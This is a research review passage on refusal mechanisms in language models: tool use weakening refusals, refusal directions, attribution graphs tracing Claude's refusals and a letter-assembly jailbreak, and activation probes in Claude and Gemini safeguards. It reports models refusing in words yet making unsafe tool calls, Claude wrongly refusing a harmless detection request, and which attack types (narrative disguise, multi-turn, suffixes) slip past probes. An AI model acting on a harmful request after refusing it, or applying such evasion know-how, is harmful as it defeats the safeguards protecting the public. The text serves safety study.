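*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful tasks in several settings. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models. In the middle column, the models could see the relevant tools but had instructions to answer in prose.

| Model | Conversation | Tools visible | Told to call a tool |
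|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Making tools visible to the model reduced refusal, even before it was told to use them. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but offered no tools had little consistent effect.

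The models still represented harm. A harm direction from ordinary conversation separated harmful from harmless tool requests with scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools raise the level of harm needed for a refusal. For example, a model might refuse requests with a harm reading above 2 in conversation but only above 5 with tools, so it would refuse a request with a reading of 4 in conversation and answer it with tools. This assumes that a reading of 4 means the same in both settings, which is uncertain because their harm directions had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71.

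Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse individual requests in chat still act on them when given tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools, and checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Models sometimes refused in words but made an unsafe call in the same reply. Gemma 3 27B, for example, declined to retrieve a patient's record without an access request, then called the retrieval tool and asked for protected data.

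### What the refusal direction does to tool calls

Gupta and colleagues computed one direction by comparing harmful requests with benign ones, and another by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered. The cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 mentioned earlier are between these two directions. This overlap doesn't show that harm and refusal are one signal, because both directions come from the same position in the prompt, and models refuse most harmful requests and few benign ones.

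When tools were available, activations along the harmful–benign direction fell in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, and lower values predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar shift along their harm direction, but it was no larger than the shift along random directions, so the fall may be part of a general change in the activations.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the fall causes unsafe calls by using activation patching to restore each prompt's value along the direction to what it was without tools. In a separate experiment, they removed the direction.

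| Model | Chat refusals that became unsafe calls | Unsafe calls stopped by patching | Unsafe calls replaced by safe ones | Unsafe-call rate when direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 24% | 9% | 46% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 20% | 6% | 33% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 23% | 13% | 3% | 45% → 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 13% → 0% (broken output) |
| Command R7B | 10% | 34% | 6% | 12% → 18% |

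The third column includes the calls in the fourth. In four models, patching stopped only a minority of unsafe calls, mostly by preventing the model from making any call at all. That is a good result for a harmful request, but steering strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also stopped 87% to 90% of legitimate ones. Weaker steering worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign tool use.

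Removing the direction made unsafe calls rarer in Qwen and Llama, the opposite of the expected effect. The choice of direction may partly explain this. In ordinary chat, removing it increased refusals in Qwen and Gemma, so in those two models it fails the basic test for a refusal direction. Gupta and colleagues selected layers more than 80% of the way through each model, and only Command R7B's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removal leaves predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that this direction controls tool calls poorly, but a better-chosen one might control them better.

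### How close the tested models are to current ones

All these models have open weights, and none exceeds 70 billion parameters. The evidence on rewritten reasoning comes from one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the developers documented no safety-specific training for the distilled model. gpt-oss-20b is a better guide to newer reasoning models, because OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about a safety policy. Once its reasoning was fixed, whether it refused was almost fully determined, but removing either direction still eliminated most refusals.

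Gemma 4, from 2026, is the most recent family in the tool experiments and resisted attack comparatively well. Rodríguez and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes on requests that each model refused both with and without tools. With tools, the search broke 20% to 25% of Gemma 4's refusals, compared with 83% to 100% in the two Llama models. Without tools, it broke none in either family. They also found that the models used partly different MLP neurons to represent harm in tool use and in conversation. They could show this only in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through selected parts of the network, so the finding may not extend to models with that design, such as gpt-oss-20b.

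Both tool studies switched reasoning off, though Rodríguez and colleagues could do so only in models that allowed it. The studies therefore leave open how refusal works in an agent that reasons before it calls a tool. That reasoning could restore the refusal that tools weaken, or it could supply text that leads the model to comply. Repeating the experiment with fixed and rewritten reasoning, using tool calls as the outcome, would distinguish these two possibilities.

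## Evidence from production models

Almost all the experiments so far used open models, because reading or editing activations requires access to a model's weights. Evidence about the models that companies sell has to come from the companies themselves. Anthropic has traced a refusal and a jailbreak through one of its Claude models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described safeguards that read a model's activations while people use it.

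### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers that approximates their outputs using 30 million features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had developed the method on a smaller model in *Circuit Tracing*.

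For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier in the model:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, and $e_t$ is the part of the input to $t$ that comes from error terms. If two features contribute 3 and 2 and the errors contribute 5, half of the input is unexplained. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and their contributions as arrows, leaving out any that hardly affect the output.

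The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate features in Claude itself and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts.

### From specific harms to a harmful request

In one case, Claude is asked to write an advertisement that recommends cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Neither product is a forbidden topic, so the model has to infer the danger. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced what contributed to the model producing that word.

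They then looked for connections between features that hold across prompts. Some features respond to one particular danger, such as a backdoor in software, mostly in text that resembles pretraining data. These activate more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one in a conversation. The general features promote a refusal and are often active on the line breaks between the request and the reply. These line breaks correspond to the post-instruction tokens where Arditi and colleagues usually found their refusal direction.

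Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects these to a general representation of a harmful request. They support this by reporting very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary can only learn features that are active in its training text, and pretraining text seldom includes an assistant refusing. The hypothesis does fit the signal that Arditi and colleagues found in base models.

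Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Several dozen features consistently influenced the refusals, and the vectors these features write formed loose groups. They conclude that the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear classifier, which is consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in open models.

### A jailbreak recognised too late

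The study's jailbreak hides the key word of a request for weapon instructions, so the model has to piece the word together. Claude wrote the word, began to comply and then refused in its next sentence.

The graph shows that Claude did not understand the word as soon as it wrote it. Separate groups of features each promoted a fragment of the word, and the fragments combined only in the output probabilities. No feature for the weapon was involved. Claude also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, as we would expect if it was assembling letters without representing the whole word.

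The next table follows the reply from that point. The feature activations are relative to those on a direct request, which Claude refuses.

| Point in the reply | Features related to the harm | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden word written out | Two harmful-request features at about 30% and 10% | Negligible |
| Request restated in the model's own words | Features for making the weapon at about 80% | About 5% |
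| First word of the answer | Not reported | About 30% |
| Rest of the sentence | Not reported | Very low |
| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features promote a refusal | Claude refuses |

After writing the weapon's name, Claude represented the weapon but had not yet connected it with the request to make one. To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for making the weapon at that word, which could make the model refuse at once. Activating more general features for the weapon raised the chance of refusal to only 6%. The successful edit set the feature to ten times the activation it later reached naturally, so the experiment shows that the missing connection could trigger a refusal, but not how strong that connection would normally have to be.

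The model continued after restating the request, even though it had most of the relevant information by then. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to pressure to finish a grammatical sentence. The 30% figure fits their explanation, because at that point, unlike a few words later, the sentence could still end grammatically in a refusal to give details. When they got the model to write without sentence breaks, it complied for longer.

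This case combines two explanations of jailbreaks that earlier sections treated as alternatives. Claude first failed to recognise the harm, then recognised it but kept answering. The second failure resembles the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described, except that Claude recovered at the next sentence. The attack was also fragile, since changing one innocuous word in the prompt made Claude likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request.

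### Refusing for the wrong reason

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, examines an attack that Claude refused, in which the prompt spelled out the dangerous word letter by letter. The researchers had expected the features for making a weapon to drive this refusal too, but the graph contained none of them. The verb in the request also had little weight in the graph.

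The researchers therefore changed the verb so that the user was asking how to detect the weapon, which is harmless. Claude still refused, and wrongly described the request as one to create explosives. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, it described the request correctly. Beginning a refusal apparently commits the model to naming something it would refuse, just as beginning an answer had committed it to continuing.

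Anthropic speculates that the spelled-out word resembled jailbreaks in the training data, but the cause is unknown because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from error terms. The case does show that a correct refusal can depend on the form of a request and have little to do with its meaning, and a test that counts only refusals would score such a refusal as a success.

### The missing attention

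Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. The graphs hold attention weights fixed, which is a particular problem for explaining refusal. When the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence and kept attention fixed, Claude refused without its usual "However". When they let attention change, Claude kept complying. The main route from the sentence break to the refusal must therefore run through changes in attention, which the graphs leave out.

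Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address part of this gap. They write the activation at each position as a sum of features and expand a head's attention score into pairs:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i \cdot W_{QK}\, g_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The $f_i$ are features at the position that attends, the $g_j$ are features at the position it attends to, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their activations. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In a multiple-choice question, for example, one large term came from a feature that marks the correct answer.

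The examples don't include refusal. The method also explains one token's score at a time, so explaining how a suffix draws attention away from a request would require considering the scores of the suffix and the request together.

One of their edits is relevant to the conflicting results from removing heads in open models. To stop Claude from copying a name, they had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits. They suspect that other heads normally compensate for the edited ones. If so, compensation also occurs in a production model, at least on this task.

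*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust labels such as "safety head". It examined individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across varied text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. For example, a head that earlier work had linked to counting line width also joined the two halves of a year and the pieces of long words. The study did not examine refusal heads, but heads that researchers select using only harmful prompts could also have unrelated functions.

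Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it also experimented with attribution graphs as part of that model's alignment assessment. Lindsey and colleagues had cautioned that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily miss the relevant computation.

### A probe inside Claude's safeguards

Deployed safeguards use activations for a simpler purpose, which is to decide whether to stop a conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and works in two stages:

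1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations from all layers at each token and computes a harm score. A running average keeps one unusual token from triggering it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange. This classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

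The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of all traffic.

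Anthropic measured protection by paying people to look for jailbreaks. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
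| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in protection is less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two classifiers in sequence, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The systems are also harder to compare because they protected different Claude models and the rewards for finding jailbreaks changed. No tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme found such attacks on the two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

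A separate test used about 7,000 recorded attempts to jailbreak Claude. With both set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attempts and did nearly as well as the fine-tuned Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A smaller text classifier ranked the attempts more like the Haiku classifier than the probe did, so combining the Haiku classifier with the probe worked better than combining it with the smaller classifier. The activations seem to contain information that text classifiers don't fully use.

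### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used only activations from the prompt, taken at one middle layer. False alarms are hard to avoid because harmless security questions closely resemble harmful ones.

Long prompts were the main technical problem. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is about −1, so a probe that averages scores over the prompt fails to detect the passage. Weighting the tokens by attention may not be enough, because many harmless tokens can still outweigh the passage, as they can in an attention head.

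The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. In the example, this gives 5. The table compares the selected probe with both a linear probe that averages over the prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

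| Input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Plain requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
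| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised as a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would block 7,000 of every million harmless requests, too many for it to be used alone. Kramár and colleagues therefore pass uncertain cases to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

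Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes against cyber misuse. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of one chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company uses probes to monitor three categories of use and restricts access to vetted partners.

### Detection and decision

These systems can work only if jailbreaks leave some sign of harm in the activations. When a probe catches an attack that the model was about to answer, the activations contained usable evidence of harm that did not lead to a refusal. Yin and colleagues had already shown this with their detector in small open models.

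The evidence is weaker on whether the model still recognises the request. The Claude probe also reads the reply, so it may detect the harmful text the model is writing. The Gemini probes avoid this problem, but the selected probe missed 2.4% of jailbroken requests and 8.6% of plain ones, which suggests it may react partly to the jailbreak text. Kramár and colleagues also applied the known jailbreaks to all their harmful prompts, so the set can include attempts that Gemini would have refused.

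The probes with results of 70.5% and 2.4% in the table both read the same model's activations on the same jailbreaks. So when a simple probe fails, as some did in the studies of open models, the activations may still contain the signal in a form that the probe cannot detect.

Using a signal to detect an attack doesn't show that the model uses that signal to decide whether to refuse. The signal can still be used in a safeguard, because the company can stop the reply from outside the model.

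### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Arditi and colleagues' experiment on an open model, but only Anthropic can repeat the edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has published interactive graphs and a demonstration of some of the model's attention heads, but readers can inspect only what it chose to release. Outsiders also cannot tell how closely the probes deployed in Gemini match those in the paper.

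The UK and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI have tested attacks on various versions of Anthropic's classifier system. Such tests measure how well the system blocks attacks, but they don't reveal which internal signal stopped an attack. Safeguards also differ between users. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, its generally released models run with classifiers on inputs and outputs, while cyber evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards.

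Written reports can also be incomplete. In a risk report under its current safety policy, Anthropic removed text it considered dangerous or commercially sensitive. It gives the full version to an internal review team and some external reviewers, and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate.

A company can also overlook a gap in its coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an earlier risk assessment had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". A classifier's detection rate applies only to the traffic that passes through it, and outsiders have to rely on the company to say which traffic that is.
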